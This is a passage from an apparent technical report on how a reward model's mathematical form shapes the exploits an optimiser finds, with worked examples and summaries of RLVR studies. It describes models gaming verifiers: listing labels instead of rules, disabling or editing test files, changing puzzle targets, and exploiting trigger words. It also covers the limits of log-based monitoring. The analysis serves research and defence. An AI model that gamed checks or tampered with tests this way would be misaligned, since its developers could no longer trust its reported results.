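# How a reward model's functional form shapes the exploits an optimiser finds

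## Reward models, optimisers and exploits, with one worked example

A reward model is a function that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers use the scores to train the system, or to choose among several of its outputs, because they cannot write down in full what makes an answer helpful or a program correct. The score is called the proxy reward, to distinguish it from the true reward, which is what the developers care about. The two nearly always differ on some outputs, and a procedure that searches hard for high scores tends to find outputs whose scores are too high.

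The mathematical shape of the reward model partly determines where those places are. A straight line fitted to a few observations keeps rising indefinitely. A pass mark gives no extra reward for doing better than passing, and a capped score flattens out near its ceiling. It is an open and practical question how much a developer can predict from the shape alone about what will go wrong.

Most of the research concerns language models, so this section uses their vocabulary. The policy is the system being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each input. The input is a prompt and the output is a response. The optimiser is any procedure that seeks high proxy reward. In the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) uses "reward model" for hand-written rules and automatic tests as well as trained networks, and notes that other writers call the same thing a verifier or an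 evaluator. The broad definition suits this report because rules, like networks, have a functional form.

### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. So developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and fit a scoring function to the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

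P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 100 to every score does not change the probabilities, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

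Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with a small one that produces a single number. The language model turns the prompt and response into a list of features (768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2, 12,288 for GPT-3), and the new layer computes a weighted sum of them. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually train for only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

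A comparison between two replies records which one a person preferred, but not why. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking for recent news. The person preferred the second reply, which was correct, longer and more cautious. A reward model can fit this pair by giving credit for any of these qualities. Many other pairs will narrow down the possibilities, but only for the kinds of response they contain.

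### Passing or failing an answer

Some tasks have answers that a program can check. A verifier is a reward model that compares an output with a rule, a test or a known solution and usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training against such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A few lines of code extract the final number from the response and compare it with 77, so the reasoning that led to the number does not affect the score. For a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number, the verifier runs the code on n = 0, 1 and 10 and gives a reward of 1 if all three results are right. Some developers give partial credit for each test passed.

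Three tests cannot fully specify a function. Code that returned 0, 1 and 55 for those three inputs and wrong values for all others would pass. It would be an accepted error, which is a wrong answer that a verifier passes.

How much this matters is disputed. Lambert remarks that most setups for such tasks do without a learned reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation there, but that claim of robustness seems too optimistic. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, cite experiments on inductive reasoning, in which a model has to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR often listed the label of each example instead of giving a rule, and the verifier accepted these answers because it checked only the labels. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes how other researchers have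 tried to remedy the problem by supplementing the verifier with a learned preference model, or with a language model that checks whether the response does what the instruction intended. Either addition requires running another model throughout training, and brings back the errors of a learned score along with its benefits.

### How optimisers raise the score

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In policy-gradient training, the policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and the optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make that output more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was bad. The change in the parameters is proportional to Ψ · ∇ log π(output), where the gradient term is the direction that increases the output's probability π, and Ψ measures how good the output was. Using raw scores as Ψ makes the updates noisy, so most algorithms subtract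 a baseline, which is roughly the policy's average score for the same prompt. The difference is called the advantage.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the policy's other attempts. The policy answers the same prompt many times, 64 in that work, and each answer gets

advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

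GRPO saves memory and computation by not training the second large network that earlier methods used to estimate the baseline. It keeps an older safeguard that limits how far one batch of answers can change the policy.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out the advantage calculation for a pass-or-fail verifier. If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is about +2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A wrong answer that the verifier passes gets the same advantage as a correct answer in the same group, and that advantage is largest when it is the only pass.

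Best-of-n samples n outputs from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. It does not change the policy, and it can only return an output that the policy produced. Rejection sampling is a related method that also trains the policy on the highest-scoring outputs. According to Lambert, successful versions of rejection sampling have drawn 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. He also notes that best-of-n shifts the distribution of outputs much less from its starting point than reinforcement learning does.

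The standard measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average of log p(y) − log p₀(y) over outputs y drawn from the current policy p, where p₀ is a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. A KL penalty subtracts β times this quantity from the reward. The policy that does best under reward minus penalty has a known form:

p(y) is proportional to p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

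An output's probability thus grows exponentially with its proxy reward, faster when β is small, and an output with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the reference and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. When a verifier supplies the reward, many developers now switch the penalty off, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a recipe for mathematical reasoning with tools, omits it. The penalty is limited because it contains no information about which high-scoring outputs are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that a correction that uses only the policy and the verifier cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses.

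### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a behaviour that gains proxy reward because of an error in the reward model, not because it achieves true reward. The Fibonacci function with three memorised outputs is an example. Reward hacking is a pattern during optimisation in which proxy reward rises while true reward falls.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some policy above another that has a higher true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom produces no such reversal, even though it leaves out the kitchen. Avoiding reversals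 with an incomplete proxy like this depends on having a short list of possible policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that almost any imperfect proxy is hackable over the set of all policies.

Exploits can also spread without reward hacking. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, and they divide responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected errors. Suppose the verifier passes 50% of responses, and 10% of those passes are accepted errors. Then 45% of all responses are correct. Training raises the pass rate to 60%. If accepted errors now make up 20% of passes, exploits have more than doubled, from 5% of all responses to 12%, but the policy has still improved at the task because 48% of responses are correct. If accepted errors make up 30% of passes, correct responses have fallen to 42%, which is reward hacking. A developer who watches only the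 proxy reward sees it rise from 50% to 60% in both cases.

More generally, let p be the pass rate, q the share of passes that are accepted errors, and p′ and q′ their rates of change. True reward falls whenever p·q′ > (1 − q)·p′, that is, whenever the growing share of errors among passes removes more correct responses than the rising pass rate adds.

In an honest failure, the policy attempts the task and gets it wrong, and the reward model correctly gives it a low score, so further training makes the mistake less likely. An honest mistake that the reward model accepts is harder to classify. Moya and colleagues count it with the other accepted errors, which seems right, since the optimiser reinforces the response whatever produced it and the definition of an exploit does not require intent.

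Tampering with the reward channel raises the recorded score by corrupting the process that produces it, for example by altering a sensor or overwriting the memory that holds the reward. A policy that rewrites the test file is tampering, whereas one that writes code to slip past the tests is exploiting the verifier. The difference matters because the shape of a reward function can explain a behaviour only while that function still computes the score. Skalse and colleagues warn that the line is imprecise, because a reward function may depend on the state of the sensors or files, in which case tampering is another behaviour that it scores wrongly. In an example they mention, a robot placed itself between the camera and the object it had to grasp, and the reward model scored this too highly. This is a borderline case, but it counts as an exploit because the camera was working correctly.

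Exploitation also differs from overfitting. Lambert explains that an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that exploits a reward model may get high proxy reward even on new prompts, because the wrong behaviour it has learned generalises to them.

### Functional form, data and search

The functional form of a reward model is the family of functions it belongs to, including any cap on its output and any rule for combining several models, such as taking the lowest of three scores. Straight lines are one such family. Functions that jump once from one value to another are a second, and the point where the jump happens is called the threshold.

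A reward model's form limits which scores are possible. Training data then select one of the functions the form allows, and the optimiser searches for outputs that this function scores highly. In the linear reward model that Liu and colleagues describe, the designer first decides that the score will be a weighted sum of features, and comparisons then determine the weights. Wu similarly treats the source of the feedback, the design of the reward model and the learning strategy as separate choices. For a verifier that runs unit tests, the form is a function with the values 0 and 1, and the tests serve as the data. The division is somewhat less clear for neural networks, because their form allows so many functions that it rules out very little, and much depends on the data and how training fits them.

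A reward model's functional form matters most for inputs unlike its training examples. Functions from different families can agree on every training example but extrapolate very differently to those inputs. An optimiser searches for high values among all the inputs it can reach, which might suggest the strong claim that the form determines the exploit.

### One policy, several reward models

In this example, a policy controls only the length of its answer, x, which ranges from 0 to 20. The true reward is 10x − x², which peaks at 25 when x = 5, then falls to zero at x = 10 and −200 at x = 20. This represents answers that become more helpful with length up to a point, then become too long for the reader. Length is a realistic choice because early training on human preferences tended to lengthen answers for what Lambert calls "marginal gains on preference rankings".

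The reward model's training data contain four answers, of lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, with their exact true rewards of 9, 16, 21 and 24. Using direct scores instead of comparisons keeps the arithmetic short. The optimiser finds the length with the highest proxy reward after subtracting 0.01 per unit of length. The true reward has a formula here, but in most experiments researchers have to replace it with a stronger reward model, called a gold reward. The example illustrates mechanisms and doesn't show how often real reward models fail in these ways.

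| Form of the reward model | Length the optimiser picks | Proxy reward there, before the length cost | True reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 2.5 (12.5 below, 22.5 from there on) | 2.5 | 22.5 | 18.75 |
| Least-squares line, 5 + 5x | 20 | 105 | −200 |
| Points joined, last segment continued as 12 + 3x | 20 | 72 | −200 |
| The line passed through a logistic cap centred on 17.5 | about 3.74 | about 0.998 (scale of 0 to 1) | about 23.4 |
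| Line, joined segments and quadratic, average score | about 9 | about 32.7 | about 9 |
| Line, joined segments and quadratic, lowest score | about 5 | about 25 | about 25 |
| Line and joined segments only, average score | 20 | 88.5 | −200 |
| Line and joined segments only, lowest score | 20 | 72 | −200 |

The step comes from splitting the data at 2.5 and averaging each half. Beyond the threshold, extra length adds no reward and still incurs a penalty of 0.01 per unit, so the optimiser stops at the shortest length that qualifies, which gives a mediocre but harmless result. Without the length penalty, every answer from 2.5 to 20 would tie, forming a flat region, a set of outputs with equal reward. The optimiser would then have no basis for choosing the answer worth 25 over the one worth −200.

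The straight line fits reasonably well, missing each of the four training points by exactly 1. But it adds 5 for every unit of length, against a penalty of 0.01, so the optimiser chooses the longest answer permitted. If answers could have length 40, it would choose 40. Joining the points fits the data perfectly but leads to the same answer, because the last segment still rises by 3 per unit. The step misses two of the training points by 3.5. It fits worst of these reward models but does the least damage, so a developer who chose by accuracy on the training data would have chosen the wrong model.

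The logistic cap subtracts 17.5 from the line and passes the result through σ, which gives σ(5x − 12.5), a score between 0 and 1. The curve rises everywhere, so it keeps the line's mistake of ranking a length of 20 above a length of 5. But the gain from each further unit eventually shrinks. The slope is 5σ(1 − σ), which drops below the length penalty of 0.01 per unit at about x = 3.74, so the optimiser stops there. Without the penalty, the highest score would be at 20 again.

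An ensemble combines several reward models into one score. Here the members are the line, the joined segments and a quadratic fitted to the same four points, which recovers 10x − x² exactly. When the combined score is the average, the members' slopes are 5, 3 and 10 − 2x, which sum to zero at x = 9, so the optimiser stops short of 20 but still overshoots the true peak at x = 5. When the combined score is the lowest of the three, the quadratic supplies it at every length beyond 4, and the optimiser stops at the true peak. Without the quadratic, both rules send the optimiser to 20, because the line and the segments both overrate long answers. Neither averaging nor taking the lowest score can remove a shared error, which is one that all members make on the same output.

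Changing the data can change the result even when the functional form stays the same. If we add a fifth answer, of length 8 with a true reward of 16, the refitted line still rises by about 0.63 per unit, so the optimiser still goes to 20. The joined segments now turn downwards after x = 4, so the optimiser stops there, with a true reward of 24.

The exploit also depends on how the optimiser searches. With the original line as the reward model, best-of-n can't return an answer longer than 4 if it draws from a policy whose answers all have lengths between 1 and 4. An optimiser under a KL penalty with coefficient β can go further. If the reference policy's lengths follow a normal distribution with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1, optimising against the line raises the mean by 5/β, ignoring the ends of the range and the tiny length penalty. With β at 2, the mean rises to 5, the best possible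 length. With β at 0.5, it rises to 12.5, where the true reward is about −31.

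## Flat regions, where the reward does not tell answers apart

The one-step reward model in the worked example gives 12.5 to every answer shorter than 2.5 and 22.5 to every other answer. A policy that writes only answers of length 1 or 2 gets 12.5 each time, so those answers give an optimiser no difference in reward to learn from, even though answers just over the threshold are better. A policy whose answers range from 5 to 20 in length gets 22.5 each time, whether the answer is worth 25 or −200.

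These are separate problems. The short-answer policy stops learning because all its answers get the same reward. The long-answer policy has reached a flat region where good and bad answers get the same reward, so other factors determine which ones it ends up giving. Exploits depend mainly on this second problem, but it is easier to understand once it is clear how learning stalls.

### When learning stops

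Policy-gradient training weights each output by how far its reward lies from the average. If the policy's likely outputs all have nearly the same reward, those weights are close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes. The usual measure of this spread is the reward variance, the average squared distance between an output's reward and the mean reward for that prompt. The length of the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward (the square root of the variance) multiplied by a factor that depends only on the policy.

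For a pass-or-fail verifier with a pass rate of p, the variance is p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when half the attempts pass and falls to zero when all pass or all fail. In GRPO, as *SPPO* (2026) derives, a pass and a fail have advantages of about

√((1 − p)/p) and −√(p/(1 − p))

If one answer in a group of eight passes, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. If all eight pass, the advantage formula divides zero by zero, and implementations set every advantage to zero by convention, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains.

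Training can stop when every attempt in a group fails. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small language model solved 0.08% of a set of school mathematics problems under one prompt format, so a group of eight attempts had a 99.4% chance of containing no success. With the same verifier, a prompt containing three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then gave the optimiser something to learn from.

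*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between a model's relative performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts failed. This somewhat overstates the harm, since a weaker model will also fail more problems outright for other reasons. Flat prompts still have some effect on training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* isolated 190 problems on which a model had either passed or failed all 512 attempts. On these problems, the KL penalty dominated the update, which mostly held the policy near its reference. Some training recipes discard groups of attempts that all pass or all fail.

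Learned reward models rarely give exact ties, but they can come close. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance of the reward. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. Their proof shows that the higher derivatives shrink along with the variance. This step is needed because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly during training.

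The bound holds however accurate the reward model is, where accuracy is the share of output pairs it ranks correctly. Because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give all the likely outputs nearly equal scores, which makes the variance low. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model raises it faster because it scores a single good output far above all the others.

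In their main experiment, they trained the language model Pythia-2.8B with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the differences between the gold reward's scores while keeping their ranking.

| Reward model | Variance under the starting policy | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
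| Five fitted models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59% to 66% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the fitted ones. After one pass through the prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the rise in proxy reward and 0.834 with the rise in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs had correlations of −0.762 and −0.283 with the same two rises. The negative correlations come from a few reward models, one of which the experimenters built to be accurate and flat, and Razin and colleagues warn that the relationship can differ for other sets. A fitted model could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, at least for the first couple of passes. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the fitted models and sometimes fell, because of reward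 hacking. Low variance slows this hacking too, but only by slowing all of the policy's learning.

The effect of a flat region depends on the optimiser. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which magnifies small differences but cannot separate answers with exactly equal scores. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for it, however small the differences in score.

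Flatness in this sense depends on the policy as well as the reward model's functional form. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn quickly from one reward model and arbitrarily slowly from another, while a different policy does the reverse. A step function has flat regions, but training stalls only if the policy's outputs all fall on the same side of the step.

### What decides between equally rewarded answers

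Suppose the policy reaches the accepted set, meaning all the answers that a verifier passes. Under a KL penalty, two answers with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the reference policy, which follows from the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). If the reference policy gives 20% correct answers, 5% accepted errors and 75% rejected answers, then a weak penalty leads to about 80% correct answers and 20% accepted errors. The accepted errors, which are the exploit, become four times as common, but their ratio to correct answers stays at 1 to 4.

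That is where training would end if it reached the optimum. Gradient ascent on the reward alone behaves differently. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a softmax policy, which has one adjustable number for each outcome and makes the outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of that number. The log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

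pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

where p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage. If the rewards are equal, so are the advantages, and whichever outcome is already more likely pulls further ahead. It comes up more often, so it gets more of the reinforcement. Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable, but their argument is about maximising expected reward. A KL penalty changes the objective, and its optimum keeps the ratio.

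Moya and colleagues apply similar reasoning to accepted errors. The simplest case has three possible answers: a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected one, with probabilities p_G, p_H and p_N. As before, p is the pass rate, here p_G + p_H, and q is the accepted errors' share of it, p_H/p. Under exact gradient ascent on the verifier's reward,

rate of change of log(p_H/p_G) = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G)

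q grows when it is above one half and shrinks when it is below. The verifier only adds pressure to pass, and the starting probabilities determine which answer becomes dominant.

If a policy starts with 20% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 50% rejected answers, the equations predict about 28% correct answers and about 62% accepted errors when the pass rate reaches 90%. At a pass rate of 99%, correct answers have fallen to 17% and accepted errors have risen to 82%. The true reward improves for most of the climb in pass rate, then drops below its starting value. If the policy had started with 30% correct answers and 20% accepted errors, the figures for the two groups would swap, and the same verifier would have produced a policy that mostly answers correctly.

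Language models do not have a separate parameter for every answer, so training on one answer changes the probabilities of others. To handle this, Moya and colleagues define s_G, s_H and s_N as the gradients of the log-probabilities of all correct responses, all accepted errors and all rejected responses. Each is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that group's probability fastest. The share q grows exactly when

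(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

They call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For example, if most rejected responses failed because of bad formatting and the accepted errors had the most regular format, learning the format would help the errors more than the correct responses. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It arises because accepted errors supply a share q of the reinforcement, so their influence grows with their number.

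In the three-answer case, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the threshold is again one half. In general, the threshold can take any value. If leakage is positive, even a tiny share of accepted errors will grow. The condition applies only at the current moment, since all three directions shift as the policy changes.

Simulations support this. In a small artificial problem where responses shared features, Moya and colleagues started the policy with different values of q. Correctness rose when q began at 0.1 and fell throughout when q began at 0.5. When q began at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, although the three-answer rule predicts that the errors would disappear.

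They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier part wrong, so copying the hint would pass. The model first learned from demonstrations, of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and 40% were answers it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. The demonstrations had put q at about one half, where the three-answer rule predicts no movement in either direction. The model probably learned to copy because copying is a single simple behaviour that works on every prompt, whereas a correct answer needs several correct replacements.

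### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that training logs alone, however complete, can't show whether a verifier is passing wrong answers. Two training runs could have the same prompts, verifier, starting policy and random choices, but in one, every response that the verifier passes is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Both runs would sample the same first response, get the same reward and make the same update. The same would be true of every later step, because nothing in the procedure depends on whether an accepted response is correct. The two logs would therefore be identical, and a monitor that uses only the logs would have to raise an alarm in both cases or in neither, so it would be wrong in one of them.

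Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help identify them. For any accepted response, there is an assignment of right and wrong, consistent with the verifier, under which the monitor mislabels that response at least half the time. For the same reason, as shown earlier, a correction based on the record can't be guaranteed to help. If the correct responses and the accepted errors traded places, an update that suppressed the errors would suppress the correct responses instead.

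This rules out guarantees, but monitoring can still succeed on particular tasks. Anyone who knows that the answer should be a general rule can recognise a list of labels as an exploit, because that knowledge, which comes from outside the record, eliminates one of the two possibilities.

Audits supply such knowledge directly by revealing whether an accepted response is correct. The optimiser can then lower the probability of the errors they uncover. Doing this naively can also suppress correct responses, because correct and incorrect responses share parameters. In one simulation, the probabilities of both fell at first. Moya and colleagues therefore remove from the correction any component that would change how fast the pass rate is rising. Any probability the correction takes from accepted errors then goes to correct responses. On the digit task, the corrected training reached 97.2% correctness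 when audits covered every accepted response and 95.2% when they covered a quarter.

The results are impressive, but they come from a task where a program could check each digit answer exactly. The theorem behind the method also assumes that the audits cover all the accepted errors the policy produces and that the verifier never rejects a correct response. On tasks where developers use a weak verifier because they have nothing better, even auditing a quarter of the accepted responses could be expensive.

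### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports the label-listing exploit mentioned earlier. Each task describes some trains and says which of them travel east. The model must find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car", but a bare list of the eastbound trains also passes the ordinary verifier.

To tell the two apart, Helff and colleagues give the trains and cars new names and check the same answer again. A rule about red cars still passes, while a list that mentions "train0" fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. On 1,000 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (the breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83).

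More effort also produced more real solutions, from about 550 tasks at low effort to 680 at medium and 795 at high. Over the same range, the share of accepted answers that were shortcuts rose from zero at low effort to about 4.5% at medium and 9.5% at high. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, produced 184 shortcuts on the hardest 250 tasks and solved only 3% of them.

Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because none of the models trained without it produced any shortcuts. The comparison between models is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models produced no shortcuts even though they certainly had this kind of training. The third Olmo model, which had more of it, produced 13 shortcuts.

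Their controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps each, rewarding one with the ordinary verifier and the other with the renamed check. In the first run, the scores from the two verifiers rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. This is a single pair of runs on one kind of task, but the runs differed only in which verifier supplied the reward.

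Both verifiers test whether a rule labels every train correctly, so they have the same functional form, but they pass different answers. The form explains why the reward did not favour a rule over a list. The list worked as an exploit, however, only because of what the ordinary verifier did not check.

### Exploits that the policy already knows

If the starting probabilities matter as much as the equations imply, a policy's training before reinforcement learning should affect which exploit it finds. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file that tests it, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or making the test always succeed.

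With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger model. They kept only solutions that passed the tests, as is common practice, but about 1.2% of these were cheats. The filter used the same pass-or-fail check as the later training, so neither could separate cheats from genuine solutions. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But many began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating in 96% of its final answers. When the researchers removed the cheats from the demonstrations and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition.

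The demonstrations also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The verifier's form explains why neither the filter nor the optimiser favoured real solutions over cheats, but it can't fully explain this case because disabling the test is tampering.

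The cheats started far below half of all passes and still came to dominate, which the three-answer rule would not predict. Disabling the test works on every puzzle, so reinforcing it on one makes it more likely on all of them, whereas each puzzle needs its own legitimate solution. On a hard puzzle, the cheat may also be the only pass in its group, which gives it the largest possible advantage. However, Llama3.1-8B was given the same demonstrations and hardly ever cheated, and Khalifa and colleagues offer only guesses about why.

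*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle with cheats in 10% of the demonstrations, and under ordinary training the model again quickly learned to exploit the tests. Adding a second, learned reward for resembling the demonstrations raised accuracy almost to the level reached by training on the true reward, with very little cheating. Because most of the demonstrations were honest, this reward favoured real solutions over cheats that the tests scored equally. It would presumably have helped less if most of the demonstrations had been cheats.

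### A leaky test suite that did little harm

The experiments so far contain a trick that works repeatedly, but the holes in real test suites are often harder to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a widely used set of small Python exercises with about three tests each, or about 105 each in an extended version. Zhang trained one set of models on the original tests and another on the extra tests, with the same 250 exercises and five random seeds, and fixed the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

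The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but had almost no measurable effect on ability. After 400 steps, the models trained on the extra tests were only 0.20 points better on new exercises. The upper confidence bound was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance as the limit for calling the effect small. The share of passing programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones changed little, from 14.5% early in training to 15.2% late. An audit found that about half of these programs were actually wrong, and most of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests. Runs of 800 steps in two other model families showed no growth in the share of such programs, although the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise in one family.

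In 12% to 14% of the groups that contained any passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the positive reinforcement in those groups went to programs that were probably faulty. The untrained models already made the same kinds of errors, and training did not make these errors noticeably more common among the passing programs. Zhang concludes that training on leaky tests selects existing errors and does not introduce new ones, at least for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters over a few hundred steps.

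The contrast with the arithmetic puzzle probably arises because these errors had little in common. Zhang confirmed 55 wrong programs for the exercise where wrong programs earned the most reward, and no two were the same. Reinforcing one of them does little to make the others more likely and nothing to encourage wrong programs for other exercises.

Experiments with planted errors support this explanation. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the verifier for some arithmetic tasks also passed wrong answers that contained a particular trigger. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that accuracy collapsed to 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python" and levelled off at 64.3% when it was opening the answer with "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The damage tracked how often the policy already produced the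 trigger, multiplied by the advantage it gained from doing so.

When the verifier passed "python" answers only half the time, the policy stopped exploiting them. A wrong answer with the trigger then earned 0.5 on average and a correct answer earned 1, so the two were no longer in the same flat region. Verifier errors that occur at random on each attempt have a similar effect. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this case and finds that wrong answers disappear as long as the verifier passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, although some remain under a KL penalty. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts every time earns as much as a correct one, and averaging over more attempts does not change that.

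Consistent errors are easier to find before training, however. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and measured what fraction of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This fraction had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the same fraction during training. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 exercises would have removed about half of these false passes.

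## Thresholds and checks, where the reward jumps

The reward gives the optimiser no direction inside a flat region, but it jumps at the edge. The one-step reward model in the worked example had its edge at length 2.5, and the optimiser stopped exactly there.

More generally, suppose the reward jumps by J at a threshold, and moving from the output with the lowest penalty to the threshold adds a penalty of C. If J is larger than C, the optimiser goes to the threshold and stops. If J is smaller, it stays at the lowest-penalty output. In the example, J is 10 and C is 0.025 (2.5 units of length at 0.01 each). If the penalty were 5 per unit, C would be 12.5, and the optimiser would produce an answer of length zero. The size of the jump therefore determines whether the optimiser crosses the threshold, but not how far past it the optimiser goes.

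A KL penalty discourages a language model from producing outputs that are improbable under the reference policy, so the passing outputs that were most probable under that policy remain the most common. In the worked example, the reference policy's answer lengths are normally distributed with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1. If the threshold is 5, only 0.6% of its answers pass. With a jump J of 10β, about 99% of the optimised policy's answers pass, but the passing answers have an average length of only 5.32, and a jump a thousand times larger would not change that average. Best-of-n gives the same average if it picks at random among passing answers.

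How much harm this does depends on how the true reward changes near the threshold. Sometimes the true reward jumps in the same place, as in arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong and a correct answer is all anyone wanted from the policy.

A threshold can also be in the wrong place. The step at 2.5 yields a true reward of 18.75, when 25 was available at length 5. With the same optimiser, a step at 5 would have produced the ideal answer, and a step at 9 an answer worth only 9. A threshold that is too low leads to underperformance, which is hardly an exploit, because all the length the policy added also raised the true reward. One that is too high does create an exploit, since the last four units of length raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. The developer can fix either problem by moving the threshold.

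Moving the threshold does not help when the policy can pass the check without the quality it is meant to measure. If the policy can reach any length by repeating one sentence, raising the threshold from 2.5 to 5 only produces more repetition, so the developer needs a different check.

### Reward trees and an altitude limit

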